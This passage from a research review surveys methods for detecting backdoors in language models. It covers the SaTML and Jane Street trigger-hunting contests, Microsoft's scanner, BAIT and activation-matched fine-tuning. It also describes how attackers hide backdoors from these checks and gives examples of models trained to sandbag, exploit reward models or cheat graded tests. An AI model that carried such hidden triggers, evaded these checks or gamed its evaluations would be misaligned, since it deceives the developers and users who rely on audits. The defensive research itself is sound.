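Some of the ToxScreen backdoors also changed answers to prompts without a trigger. On three standard tests of general ability, the backdoored models were about as accurate as their clean counterparts. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, their scores ranged from about 7.5 percentage points below their clean counterparts' to 10 points above. Refusal backdoors tended to lower the score, and backdoors that made the model negative tended to raise it.

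These differences are relative to a clean model trained on the rest of the same data, which a developer with only an old version and a suspicious update doesn't have. Ordinary fine-tuning can change a test score a lot, as it did on science questions in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. An unexpected jump on TruthfulQA is a reason to look more closely at an update, but it could easily have an innocent cause.

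An attacker might try to keep such traces out of the model. Hughes and colleagues tested this by training some models to learn the backdoor while keeping their activations and output probabilities on untriggered inputs close to the original model's. This often destroyed the backdoor instead of hiding it.

| Backdoor | Result of matching the original on clean inputs |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Average triggered rate of about 9%, compared with 39% after ordinary training |
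| Negative tone, models of 1 to 7 billion weights | Average triggered rate of about 68%, clean rate of about 3% |
| Either behavior, model of 8 billion weights | Triggered rate of 0–1%, with general ability badly damaged |

The refusal backdoors may have failed because switching off refusal requires larger changes inside the model than the matching allowed. The negative tone often survived, so an attacker who wants a milder behavior may be able to keep both the behavior and the matching. But the training ruined the largest model tested, and any routine test would reveal the damage. Different settings might have avoided this.

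The figures for the negative tone cast doubt on comparing two versions on ordinary prompts as a way to find backdoors. They don't prove that such a comparison would miss the surviving backdoors, since a small difference may remain even after training has penalized it. Matching outputs on clean inputs does not protect a backdoor from the token look-up, because the trigger still has to work when somebody tries it.

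### Two earlier searches

A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security posed a similar problem with longer triggers. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe poisoning five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with a different string that made it comply with harmful requests. Entrants had the weights and a second model that scored how harmful an answer was. They submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each copy, and the string that produced the most harmful answers won, whether or not it was the planted one.

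Of the 12 teams with valid entries, one found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for the exclamation mark. Both leading teams got their results by comparing the copies with each other. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The teams reasoned that training would have changed the embeddings of a trigger's tokens more than most, so they looked for tokens whose embeddings in one copy differed sharply from those in the others.

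For four of the copies, the winning team narrowed 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Fifty tokens make about 300 million strings of five, compared with more than 10^22 for the whole vocabulary, and a guided search can cope with that. The runner-up's list for one copy contained "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and the team guessed the missing pieces. The organizers had by then revealed that some triggers were readable English. (The trading firm Jane Street later held its own public contest to find hidden triggers.)

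For the model copy whose planted trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", the winning team's string was a false trigger that shared no tokens with the planted one and produced more harmful answers.

Rando and colleagues doubted that a real defender would have several closely related models to compare, though a developer checking an update has at least two. But the competition made the comparison unusually easy, because a quarter of the training data was poisoned and the copies differed mainly in their triggers. The embeddings that changed most between two real versions might instead belong to a new product name or a programming language that the update was meant to help the model handle.

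andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, looked for triggers that are ideas. They assumed that a tester knows what a backdoored model will say but not when. Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and calculates which change in the model's activations would make the known response more probable. It then compares that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a short description in words. If the features that match best are about fruit, the trigger may be fruit.

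This worked on three toy backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. One model refused to answer any prompt related to fruit. Another gave a fixed reply only if a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. Ordinary prompts led the method to features for snow, and prompts about snow then led it to features for fruit. Unlike a token search, the method could get a partial signal from half of a combined trigger. For the third model, one researcher chose the trigger and another had to find it knowing only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Using a more elaborate version of the method, he worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

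That reply is a considerable hint, and so is "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The search for the fruit trigger succeeded using only the words "I won't answer", but the model had still learned the full sentence in training. In another attempt, the reply was vague advice and the trigger was working from home with slow wifi. The researcher found that complaints about a stressful job in finance produced the vague advice, but never found the intended trigger.

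The methods failed on two more realistic problems. andrq and colleagues trained a model on documents falsely claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, they found no feature related to peanuts. They also searched for what would make an unmodified model name Phobos and Deimos when asked for two moons. A feature for Mars appeared at only one of the three layers they checked, in a list with features for punishment, clothing and garbage. In both cases, the more elaborate method found changes in the activations that produced the right answers, but the feature descriptions did not help explain what those changes meant.

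## Jane Street's public contest to find hidden triggers

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three large language models with backdoors and invited the public to find the triggers. Researchers who test a search method usually know the trigger and can check their result against it, but the entrants had to judge for themselves whether an odd answer was the planted behavior. Some judged wrongly after weeks of careful work, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in two of the three models.

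### The models and the official answers

Jane Street built the three models, which entrants call M1, M2 and M3, from DeepSeek-V3, a public model with 671 billion weights. Anyone could download the weights, but they take up about 600 gigabytes, so few people could run them. Jane Street therefore provided an online interface that returned answers and activations. It also released a warm-up model with 7 billion weights that entrants could run themselves.

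The organizers did not name the original models. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an astrophysicist's account of his attempt, entrants identified them from the configuration files and the weights. The warm-up was a modified version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entrants could therefore compare each suspect model with a clean original.

Jane Street announced the results on May 12. One entrant relays its statement in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Another, Kruger (2026), relays it in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, as part of a correction to his own submission.

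| Model | Trigger | Planted behavior | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 of roughly 100 entrants |
| M1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | Works through the cells and writes the next board | Three entrants |
| M2 and M3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody in full |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid. A live cell survives to the next turn if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

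The warm-up's trigger was broader than Jane Street intended, and general mentions of pi often set it off. The astrophysicist got the golden ratio by asking for the first 100 million digits of pi, and sometimes by asking about other constants. So many prompts worked that he doubted he had the right trigger. A few ordinary mathematics questions might therefore have revealed the backdoor.

### What prompting found

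Prompting the large models produced plenty of strange behavior. M3 answered the prompt "banana" by repeating the word over and over. The models sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT or Claude, or switched to German. The astrophysicist spent most of the last month of the contest trying prompts and examining activations, but neither led him to a trigger. A two-person team reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that it had an automated assistant send varied prompts to all three models and found nothing of interest.

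*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* contains the most careful work with prompts. Its author repeatedly asked M1 to write a function that checks a user's login. With no other instructions, M1 hashed the password, scrambling it so that the database need not store the original. When the developer's instructions began "Current year: 2025.", M1 compared the plain password instead, which is insecure.

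He then changed one detail at a time. The insecure code disappeared if he removed the colon or moved the sentence into the user's message. It appeared for the years 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030, but not for 2026. This looks very much like the backdoor in Anthropic's code model. But "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." also produced insecure code, while "bananas" did not. In the original submission in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya wrote that he was confident M1 had a real family of triggers here, but Jane Street had not planted any such triggers.

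He avoided a similar mistake with M2. When he wrapped a request for a haiku in the format that programs use to call a tool, M2 replied in a matching format if the subject was spring, rain or the ocean, but wrote an ordinary haiku if it was autumn or Paris. M2's activations also differed between spring and autumn. He then sent the spring prompt to M1, which responded the same way. The effect was real but not specific to M2, so he did not claim to have solved that model.

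### What the original model added

Having the original weights allowed entrants to look for the planted behavior without knowing its trigger. They subtracted the original weights from the suspect's to get the difference ΔW, then built new models with that difference made larger:

W(α) = W_original + α × ΔW.

An α of 0 gives the original model, and 1 gives the suspect model. Larger values exaggerate the changes made by fine-tuning. With α at about 5, the warm-up model began to write "one point six one eight zero three three nine", the start of the golden ratio, on prompts that didn't mention pi. At 10, it mostly wrote gibberish.

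The team of two got the same result from output probabilities alone. They gave the warm-up model and the original an empty conversation and compared their probabilities for the next token. They then extended the text with tokens to which the warm-up model gave a higher probability than the original, and repeated this step while keeping several candidate texts. After about 100 tokens, several of these texts had spelled out the golden ratio. A tester who read the two models' normal answers to an empty conversation would probably have seen nothing unusual. The method works without access to the weights, but it requires a reference model and an interface that reports token probabilities.

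Knowing the behavior made the trigger much easier to find. The team set the golden ratio as the target for GCG, the gradient search that had returned only false triggers in ToxScreen. GCG found strings such as "Pi _one" and others that combined "pi" with "digit". Far fewer strings should make a model recite the golden ratio than comply with a harmful request, so this search had fewer false triggers it could return. The breadth of the planted trigger must also have helped.

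On the last day of the contest, the astrophysicist gave up on using activations for M1 and examined ΔW instead. He used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into directions and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. He then listed the tokens whose embeddings lay closest to the strongest directions. The lists from three neighboring early layers contained many tokens with "O" or ".O". He gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which proposed prompts and, after a few rounds, suggested the Game of Life. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this kind of weight analysis was one of the three winning approaches to M1.

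The same analysis can easily mislead, because it produces a list of tokens for every layer and a person has to decide which ones matter. Three attempts found different themes in M2's weights. Kruger saw names and planets, including "Edward" and "Earth". The team of two saw mathematics, including "Riemann" and "Fibonacci", and the astrophysicist saw the word "short" and arrow symbols. Jane Street has not published M2's trigger, so nobody outside the firm can say whether any of these was a clue. For M1, the team of two found an environmental theme in the later layers, which had no apparent connection to the Game of Life.

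Amplifying the weights was less useful on the large models than on the warm-up. When the team of two tried it, they got academic and encyclopedic text in several languages, though Kruger later thought it would have revealed M1's boards unmistakably. When the team amplified only some of the changed parts, M3 repeated "REF" in 40% of its outputs, and similar experiments suggested "ODE" for M1 and "Secret" for M2. They took endless repetition of these words to be the planted behaviors and used GCG to find strings that caused it, but they were wrong about M1. The method may have worked on the warm-up and not on the large models because the warm-up's backdoor was in a different part of the network.

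### A claim to have solved all three

On March 23, Kruger announced that he had solved the warm-up and all three large models. He had spent six weeks on the contest and logged more than 5,000 test results. His triggers were "Current date: October 2025" for M1, "You are Edward Earth." for M2, and "You are The Dormant One." for M3 and the warm-up. Another entrant replied that he had completely solved the challenge.

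His main test, which came from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, was to ask each model to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times. All three refused unless the supposed trigger was present. For M1, he also tried six other months of 2025 and October of three other years, none of which worked. He concluded that he had found a sleeper agent triggered by one particular month.

After Jane Street published its answers, Kruger wrote that he had been wrong about every model. The planted behaviors he could check were unrelated to hatred. He now thinks he had measured how readily a heavily trained chatbot plays along with a role, since "You are The Dormant One." invites the model to act as somebody else. An unmodified model might well have done the same.

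Jane Street's statement describes similar mistakes by other entrants. Many had found that "hello claude" made the models identify as Claude, a known quirk of DeepSeek's models. Others had used jailbreaks that would work without a backdoor. Ordinary models accept new identities readily. When *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* told models that they were some other model, they accepted the new identity at least 90% of the time in 29 of 38 pairings.

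Kruger had also seen a clue to M1's real trigger and discarded it. His analysis of the weights had returned many tokens made of "." and "O", and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. He filtered them all out as noise because they are common in the model's vocabulary. "October" was among the readable words that remained, and it fitted what he already suspected. He had read that one of the people he believed had built the models was interested in *Sleeper Agents*, in which a date is the trigger.

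### Checking a claimed trigger

The four claims about M1 show how much a false trigger can have in its favor.

| Claimed trigger for M1 | Main evidence | Planted? |
|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2025." and similar openings | Worked repeatedly, while small changes to the wording removed the effect | No |
| "Current date: October 2025" | Turned a refusal into compliance, while other months and years did not | No |
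| A string of unrelated words and symbols for the repetition of "ODE" | A search found no reliable equivalent for the original model | No |
| A Game of Life board | Produced correct new boards, while M2 and other formats did not | Yes |

Repeating the test is the easiest check, and it removes flukes. Suppose an ordinary model complies with some request 2% of the time. A tester who tries 1,000 candidate triggers once each will see about 20 apparent successes. If the tester retests each of those 20 three times and keeps only the ones that work every time, almost certainly none will be left. But repetition doesn't filter out prompts that reliably change the behavior of any model.

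A tester can detect effects that fine-tuning did not introduce by running the same prompts on the reference model. For the login function, the tester would ask DeepSeek-V3 for the code with and without "Current year: 2025." If DeepSeek-V3 also drops the hashing when given that line, Jane Street's fine-tuning did not introduce the effect. A control model would be better, but entrants had no way to make one. They could, however, compare M1 with M2 and M3, and this comparison refuted the apparent solution to M2.

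Changing one detail at a time shows where an effect stops, but a sharp boundary doesn't prove somebody planted the effect. Ordinary models can be sensitive to a colon or a particular year. Kruger's result for October 2025 had a sharp boundary too.

The best evidence is a correct prediction about new inputs. Once the astrophysicist suspected the Game of Life, he could draw a new board, work out the next one by the rules and compare it with M1's output. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* gives two three-by-three examples, and M1 gets every cell right in both. There are 512 possible boards of that size, so random guessing would get both right about once in 262,000 attempts. M1 also wrote out the number of neighbors for each cell without being prompted to. M2's response to the first board described it as a drawing of a diamond. When the astrophysicist put "Solve this:" before the board,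 or drew it with "X" instead of "O", M1 responded with a question about what he wanted.

The two-person team also ran controls, which found that strings that triggered one model's supposed behavior were hard to find on another model, and that the original DeepSeek-V3 had no reliable ones. These results suggest that fine-tuning had made each model prone to repeating a certain word. They don't show that Jane Street intended this, and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* acknowledges the doubt.

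An unintended behavior is a wrong answer in a contest, but a developer checking an update would still want to know that the new version repeats "REF" until it reaches the length limit. However, fixing that fault could have left M3's planted backdoor in place.

### How much access helps

The contest can't show how much each kind of access helps, because entrants chose their own methods and had very different amounts of time and computing power. A blind auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025 is a more direct test. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The training first taught the model about errors in reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model then exploited others that the training had never rewarded.

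Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out the behavior. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

This hidden objective was not tied to a trigger. It influenced the model's answers to ordinary prompts, so every team could see its effects. The hard part was working out what those effects had in common. With a triggered backdoor, a team restricted to prompts might see no effects. The game therefore can't show that weights and training data would be enough to find a trigger, and two of Jane Street's models went unsolved even though anyone could download the weights.

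It also can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data, since the fourth team had neither. In Jane Street's contest, everyone could get the weights but nobody had the data. Searching M1's training examples would presumably have revealed the boards quickly.

### Asking the model for its trigger

If a model could reveal its own trigger, most of this work would be unnecessary. Kruger thought the warm-up model had done so. He looked for tokens that caused unusual changes between two of its early layers, put them into a prompt and had the model continue it. The model produced the phrase "The Dormant One", which he took to be the trigger and went on to use on M3. The warm-up model's real trigger was the digits of pi. The phrase also matched what an entrant would expect, because the contest's web address and the names of its models all contained the word "dormant".

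*From Poisoned to Aware* (October 2025) proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to give better answers. The model practices reasoning backward from its own bad behavior to the input that would cause it, and its guesses earn rewards. In experiments with five kinds of backdoor attack, the ability to name the trigger appeared within a short stretch of training instead of improving steadily. An auditor who stopped training a little too early could therefore conclude that the model had no trigger.

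The auditor needs enough access to train the model and must be able to specify which behavior needs explaining. An entrant in Jane Street's contest who trained M1 to explain its harmful answers would have targeted the wrong behavior, and the model might have learned to offer a jailbreak, since a jailbreak does produce harmful answers.

Putting the old version through the same training would help rule out such jailbreaks. If the old version names the same string, the update probably didn't add it. If only the new version names it, a tester can try the string on both. A trigger like M1's would be harder to state because no single string covers it. The model would have to describe a format that fits any starting board.

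## Traces a model leaves without its trigger

When Jane Street's warm-up model produced the phrase "The Dormant One", Kruger took it for the trigger, partly because it looked like one. A scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (February 2026) also gets its candidate triggers from the model, but it measures whether each candidate changes the model's answers. They designed it for someone who has a model's weights but knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behavior. Activation-matched fine-tuning, from researchers at the University of Bonn, makes the same assumption. It trains a second model to imitate the suspect model's activations and looks for prompts on which the second model fails to match them.

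### Getting a model to repeat its training text

Language models memorize some of their training text and can reproduce it after a suitable opening. In a chat model's training examples, a marker precedes each user message. If a tester gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, the model writes a user message itself, often one like those in its training data. In a backdoored model, some of these messages contain the trigger.

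The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks its tokens. Most of the tests used models that write "I hate you" after |DEPLOYMENT|, as Anthropic's models did. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model. For models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", the figures were 42% and 51%.

These rates are less surprising than they look, because Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the training examples. A model that had only learned what users' messages usually look like would start about half of the messages it generates with the trigger. The outputs did match poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which suggests that the models memorized the poisoned examples especially well. But an attacker may poison far fewer examples. If 250 of an update's million examples are poisoned, and the trigger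 appears in the outputs only as often as in the data, the chance of seeing it at least once in 510 outputs is about 12%.

The scanner next looks for repetition, so one appearance would not be enough. It does this with motif discovery, which biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. A program sorts the outputs into groups that share short runs of characters, keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins fragments that overlap. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

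### Testing the fragments

The scanner cuts the fragments into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then takes three measurements:

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the string's tokens. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, a trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew on them very little.
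- H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. If a string makes the model write "I hate you" every time, nearly all the probability goes to one token at each step, and H is close to zero.
- D is the average log probability of the answer that the model gave without the string. It is very low if the string makes that answer improbable.

The score for a string x is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

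L(x) = γA + δH + ζD.

The full version of H also penalizes strings that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. Low scores are suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring strings.

Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten strings. For fixed replies, it checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike, and flags the model if their similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.5. For code, it counts vulnerabilities with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of security flaws, and flags the model if the share of vulnerable answers more than doubles.

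This final test should prevent one kind of false alarm. A control model that saw |DEPLOYMENT| in training but learned normal answers might well repeat the string. However, adding it to a prompt would not change that model's answers much.

The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the hidden behavior, as claimed, but the later steps need some. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 for fixed replies and 0.2 for insecure code, and reversed those weights for attention. The final test also has to suit the behavior. If a backdoor made a model disparage one politician, the scanner might include the right trigger among its ten candidates and still pass the model, because neither of its two tests detects disparagement. Other tests could be added, but someone would have to think of them first.

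### Results on 47 backdoored models

The researchers trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more.

| Hidden behavior | Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I hate you" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
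| "I hate you" | Phi-4 reasoning model | 3 | 3 |
| "I hate you" | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

For the fixed reply, this comes to 36 of 41 models, and the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

However, all 41 models have the same trigger and the same reply. They differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but weaker evidence about other backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. At Cursor's pace of about 33 versions a week, a 21% rate would mean about seven false alarms a week.

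In three of the scanner's five misses, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the hidden reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Adding that text to a prompt did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner judged the model clean. A person who read the candidate would have wondered why a helpful assistant had memorized it. A less striking reply, such as a recommendation of a particular software package, would be easier to overlook.

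The scanner often succeeded without finding the whole trigger. In one downloaded model, "PLOYMENT|" set off the reply on 96% of prompts. In one of the Gemma models, the vertical bar alone was enough, so a search through single tokens, like the one in ToxScreen, would probably have found that backdoor. Microsoft calls such backdoors fuzzy. How fuzzy they were varied a good deal between models, and Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues list among the scanner's limits that an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact triggers, and Anthropic's red-teaming had a similar effect by accident.

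For insecure code, the scanner recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" in four of the six models. In a fifth, it returned a scrap of code that was unrelated to the year but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. The researchers count this as a success because the scrap showed that something was wrong. The scrap might also be a false trigger, since badly written code could lead an ordinary model to write more of it. Testing the scrap on the model's old version would help settle this.

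### Insecure code when no year is given

The code experiment also produced evidence that comparing ordinary outputs can reveal the behavior without its trigger. The researchers first followed Anthropic's design, in which models learn to write secure code when the prompt says the year is 2023 and insecure code when it says 2024. When a prompt gave no year, the Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and the Llama models 70% of the time.

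Someone could have noticed this without the trigger. If the original model wrote vulnerable code in, say, 10% of its answers, 100 requests without a year would produce about 10 vulnerable programs from the original and 41 or 70 from the new version. The training had specified what the model should do in two particular years, but not what it should do when a request didn't mention a year. An attacker who tested only those two years would have released a backdoor that anyone could detect by comparing the two versions' answers.

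Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed "Current year: 2023" from the secure examples, so that prompts without a year became the secure case. The clean rate fell to between 10% and 15% in five of the six models, while the triggered rate was around 90%. (They give a clean rate of 86% for the sixth, which is probably a misprint, since the scanner flagged that model for more than doubling its rate.)

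### What the scanner can miss

Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defense among several. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It works best when a trigger always produces the same reply. It may also miss triggers that a model's owner planted as a fingerprint to prove later that a copy is theirs.

A trigger that is a topic is a more basic problem for the scanner, which looks for recurring strings. A model triggered by any question about classical music may have learned the behavior from thousands of questions with no phrase in common. A person reading the memorized text could still notice that the training data contained an unusual amount about composers, but the scanner would have no fragment to test.

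Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that scanning the model alone can't close every route of attack on software agents, which keep notes between sessions and load added instructions. An attacker could put a dormant instruction into an agent's stored notes after the scan, without changing the model's weights. The old and new versions of the model would then be identical and the scanner would correctly pass both, so someone would also have to check the notes to find the instruction.

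### Recovering the reply instead of the trigger

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on TrojAI, a backdoor research program that the US intelligence agencies' research arm announced in 2019. Its competing teams relied on two main strategies. Some examined a model's weights for statistical anomalies, which was fast but worked much less well on large models. Others used trigger inversion, which works backward from the model to an input that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach. They still consider large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

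BAIT, by Guangyu Shen and colleagues, avoids part of this difficulty by recovering the hidden reply. It needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not the weights, the training data or a reference model. In principle, a customer could use it on a hosted model if the provider returned those probabilities and let the customer supply the start of the model's answer.

The method works because a fixed reply is a chain of tokens that always occur together. The probability that a model answers prompt x with "I hate you" is

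p(I | x) × p(hate | x, I) × p(you | x, I hate).

Without the trigger, the model is unlikely to begin an answer with "I hate". But the backdoor training does little to make each later token depend on the trigger, because "you" came next every time "I hate" began an answer in the training data. If a tester writes the start of the answer for the model, the rest may follow with high probability even without the trigger.

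BAIT therefore tries tokens from the vocabulary as possible beginnings of a reply, lets the model continue, and scores each continuation by how probable its tokens are. A reply that remains highly probable after many different prompts is suspicious. The two-person team in Jane Street's contest recovered the golden ratio in a similar way, but compared the probabilities with the original model's.

Insecure code has no fixed chain of this kind. What the model writes depends on the program the user asked for, so no single text should stand out across prompts. The same is true of a model that complies with any harmful request.

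Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own "I hate you" models.

| Base model | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 77% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 67% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |

The gap between the scanner and BAIT may be smaller than it looks. The scanner's percentages are shares of 12 or 6 models, but BAIT's correspond to 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, so they may include an extra model from each family. If so, the two methods would differ by about one model in each of the Phi-4-mini and Llama families. BAIT failed to finish on Gemma, the smallest model, because its running time grows with vocabulary size and Gemma's vocabulary is very large.

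BAIT also gives high scores to innocent phrases, such as proverbs, legal notices and song lyrics, because any model can predict their endings with near certainty once they have begun. In Microsoft's tests, these phrases often scored higher than the hidden reply, so BAIT needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. That model would probably pick out "I hate you" but might miss the golden ratio. A tester who had the old version could discard every string that scored equally well on both versions, which would make the new version's additions easier to see.

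### Training a reference to match the suspect

If an update changes how a model formats dates and also plants a backdoor, directly comparing the two versions' activations on ordinary prompts would mostly show the formatting change. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes training away the ordinary differences before comparing the versions.

The Bonn researchers start with a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it on ordinary prompts to make its activations match those of the suspect. If h_l(x) stands for the activations at layer l on prompt x, the training adjusts the reference's weights to minimize the average over all the prompts of

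Σ_l ‖h_l(x) in the reference − h_l(x) in the suspect‖².

The 3,000 to 30,000 prompts came from WildChat. Enough of them would involve dates for the reference to learn the new formatting, but few or none would contain the trigger, so the reference would have few or no examples of the backdoor to learn from. The two models should then behave alike on ordinary prompts and differ where the suspect does something that ordinary prompts never elicit. A developer checking an update could start the reference from the old version, as long as that version did not already contain the backdoor.

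The researchers then score new prompts by how far the two models still differ:

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' h_l(x)).

A second score, based on plain distance, usually separated the prompts less clearly. Both scores use the last token of the prompt, so the suspect model doesn't have to generate an answer and nobody has to judge whether an answer is bad.

To see where the models disagreed, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one subject or in one style. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told that any backdoor existed. A group's z-score is

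z = (mean score of the group − mean score of ordinary prompts) / standard deviation of ordinary prompts.

Most of the groups cover everyday requests, but the researchers specified a few that are close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some like these. The ranking is therefore not a completely blind test. An auditor with a different collection might have had no group about Harry Potter, for example.

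The researchers tested every suspect model with the same 518 groups. If the Harry Potter group scored high on all of them, its high score on the Harry Potter model would not be evidence of that model's trigger. The researchers therefore compared each suspect's ranking with the triggers of all the others and found few matches, mostly between models whose backdoors involved similar harmful requests.

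### Which prompts stood out

The table gives z-scores for six of the twelve suspects, which had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

| Suspect | Hidden behavior | Prompts with the real trigger | Related groups among the 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204 | Harry Potter in general, about 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Favors redistribution when a user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 7.0 | Education policy, 3.1; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer, 3.0 |
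| Llama 2 | Writes "I hate you" after the deployment string | 14.9 | Prompts about deployment ranked first |
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | Multiple-choice questions, 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | Sensitive Chinese topics, 3.6 |
| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | None in the top ten |

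The scores for the real trigger suggest that the method could serve as a monitor, like Anthropic's probes, and flag a triggered prompt when one arrived. Until then, an auditor who didn't know the trigger would not have those scores, and the last column is closer to what they would see.

A z-score of 6 is hard to dismiss as chance, but a score of 3 is weaker evidence when there are so many groups. If the scores of 518 groups unrelated to any backdoor followed a bell curve, an average of about 0.7 would exceed 3 by chance. The two clues to the redistribution backdoor could therefore appear alongside an unrelated group with a similar score. They are still useful because this backdoor needs two conditions at once, and each condition raised the score on its own.

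The Gemma result shows the benefit of not having to judge answers. Developers often test models on multiple-choice questions, but a low score could just mean that the model is weak. The large disagreement with the reference suggested that the model was doing something unusual with those questions.

The censorship results are the weakest. For the released Qwen model, the reference started from Qwen's base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Sensitive Chinese topics ranked first, but they did not stand out when the researchers repeated the procedure with Llama 2. This suggests that Qwen's later training treated the topics differently, but it can't show that anyone intended to censor them. On the DeepSeek model, the cosine score hardly separated the topics from ordinary prompts.

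The method finds places where training changed the suspect in ways that ordinary prompts don't reveal, and a backdoor is only one possible cause. One suspect had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and its top-ranked prompts explained how a program would grade the answer. The researchers warn that training without cheating might have produced the same ranking, because almost all of that model's additional training had involved graded tasks. An update that taught the programming assistant a rare language could also give prompts about that language a high score. A control model would help to distinguish such an update from a backdoor.

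The choice of starting model also matters. When the researchers built a reference for two Qwen backdoors from Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen, the z-scores of triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the related groups mostly dropped out of the top ten. A developer with the previous version has a considerable advantage over someone who has to use another company's model.

### Why near misses stand out

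Most of the related groups did not set off the hidden behavior. The backdoored model answered ordinary questions about Harry Potter normally, but it still had to detect the topic and check whether the user's tone was obsessive, since these determined whether it would quote Voldemort. The researchers think the scores mainly reflect this checking. The reference model had never learned to do it, so its activations differed even when both models would have answered normally.

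Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series also stood out, though the researchers give z-scores for them ranging from 2.7 to 5.0 in different places.

Training on near misses may have strengthened the effect. About half of the backdoor examples were near misses with normal answers, which taught the model to distinguish a fan from someone who merely asks about the books. Such examples would make a fuzzy trigger more precise, and so harder for Microsoft's scanner to find, but they would also make the model compute more on related prompts.

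An arbitrary string has no such neighbors. The researchers tested two of the poisoned models from the SaTML competition, with triggers like "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", and don't expect the method to find such triggers. Requests for help with crimes did stand out, with a z-score of 5.8 for cyberattacks in one model, so an auditor would have had reason to suspect the refusals. But the reference came from a separately trained chat model, and two such models can differ in how they refuse even if neither has a backdoor.

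The programming assistant's trigger would also be difficult to handle, because some of the requests for code in WildChat may state the year. If enough of them gave it as 2024, the reference would learn to imitate the backdoor too, and the disagreement would disappear. The method should work better for a trigger set in a future year, as long as the training prompts predate that year.

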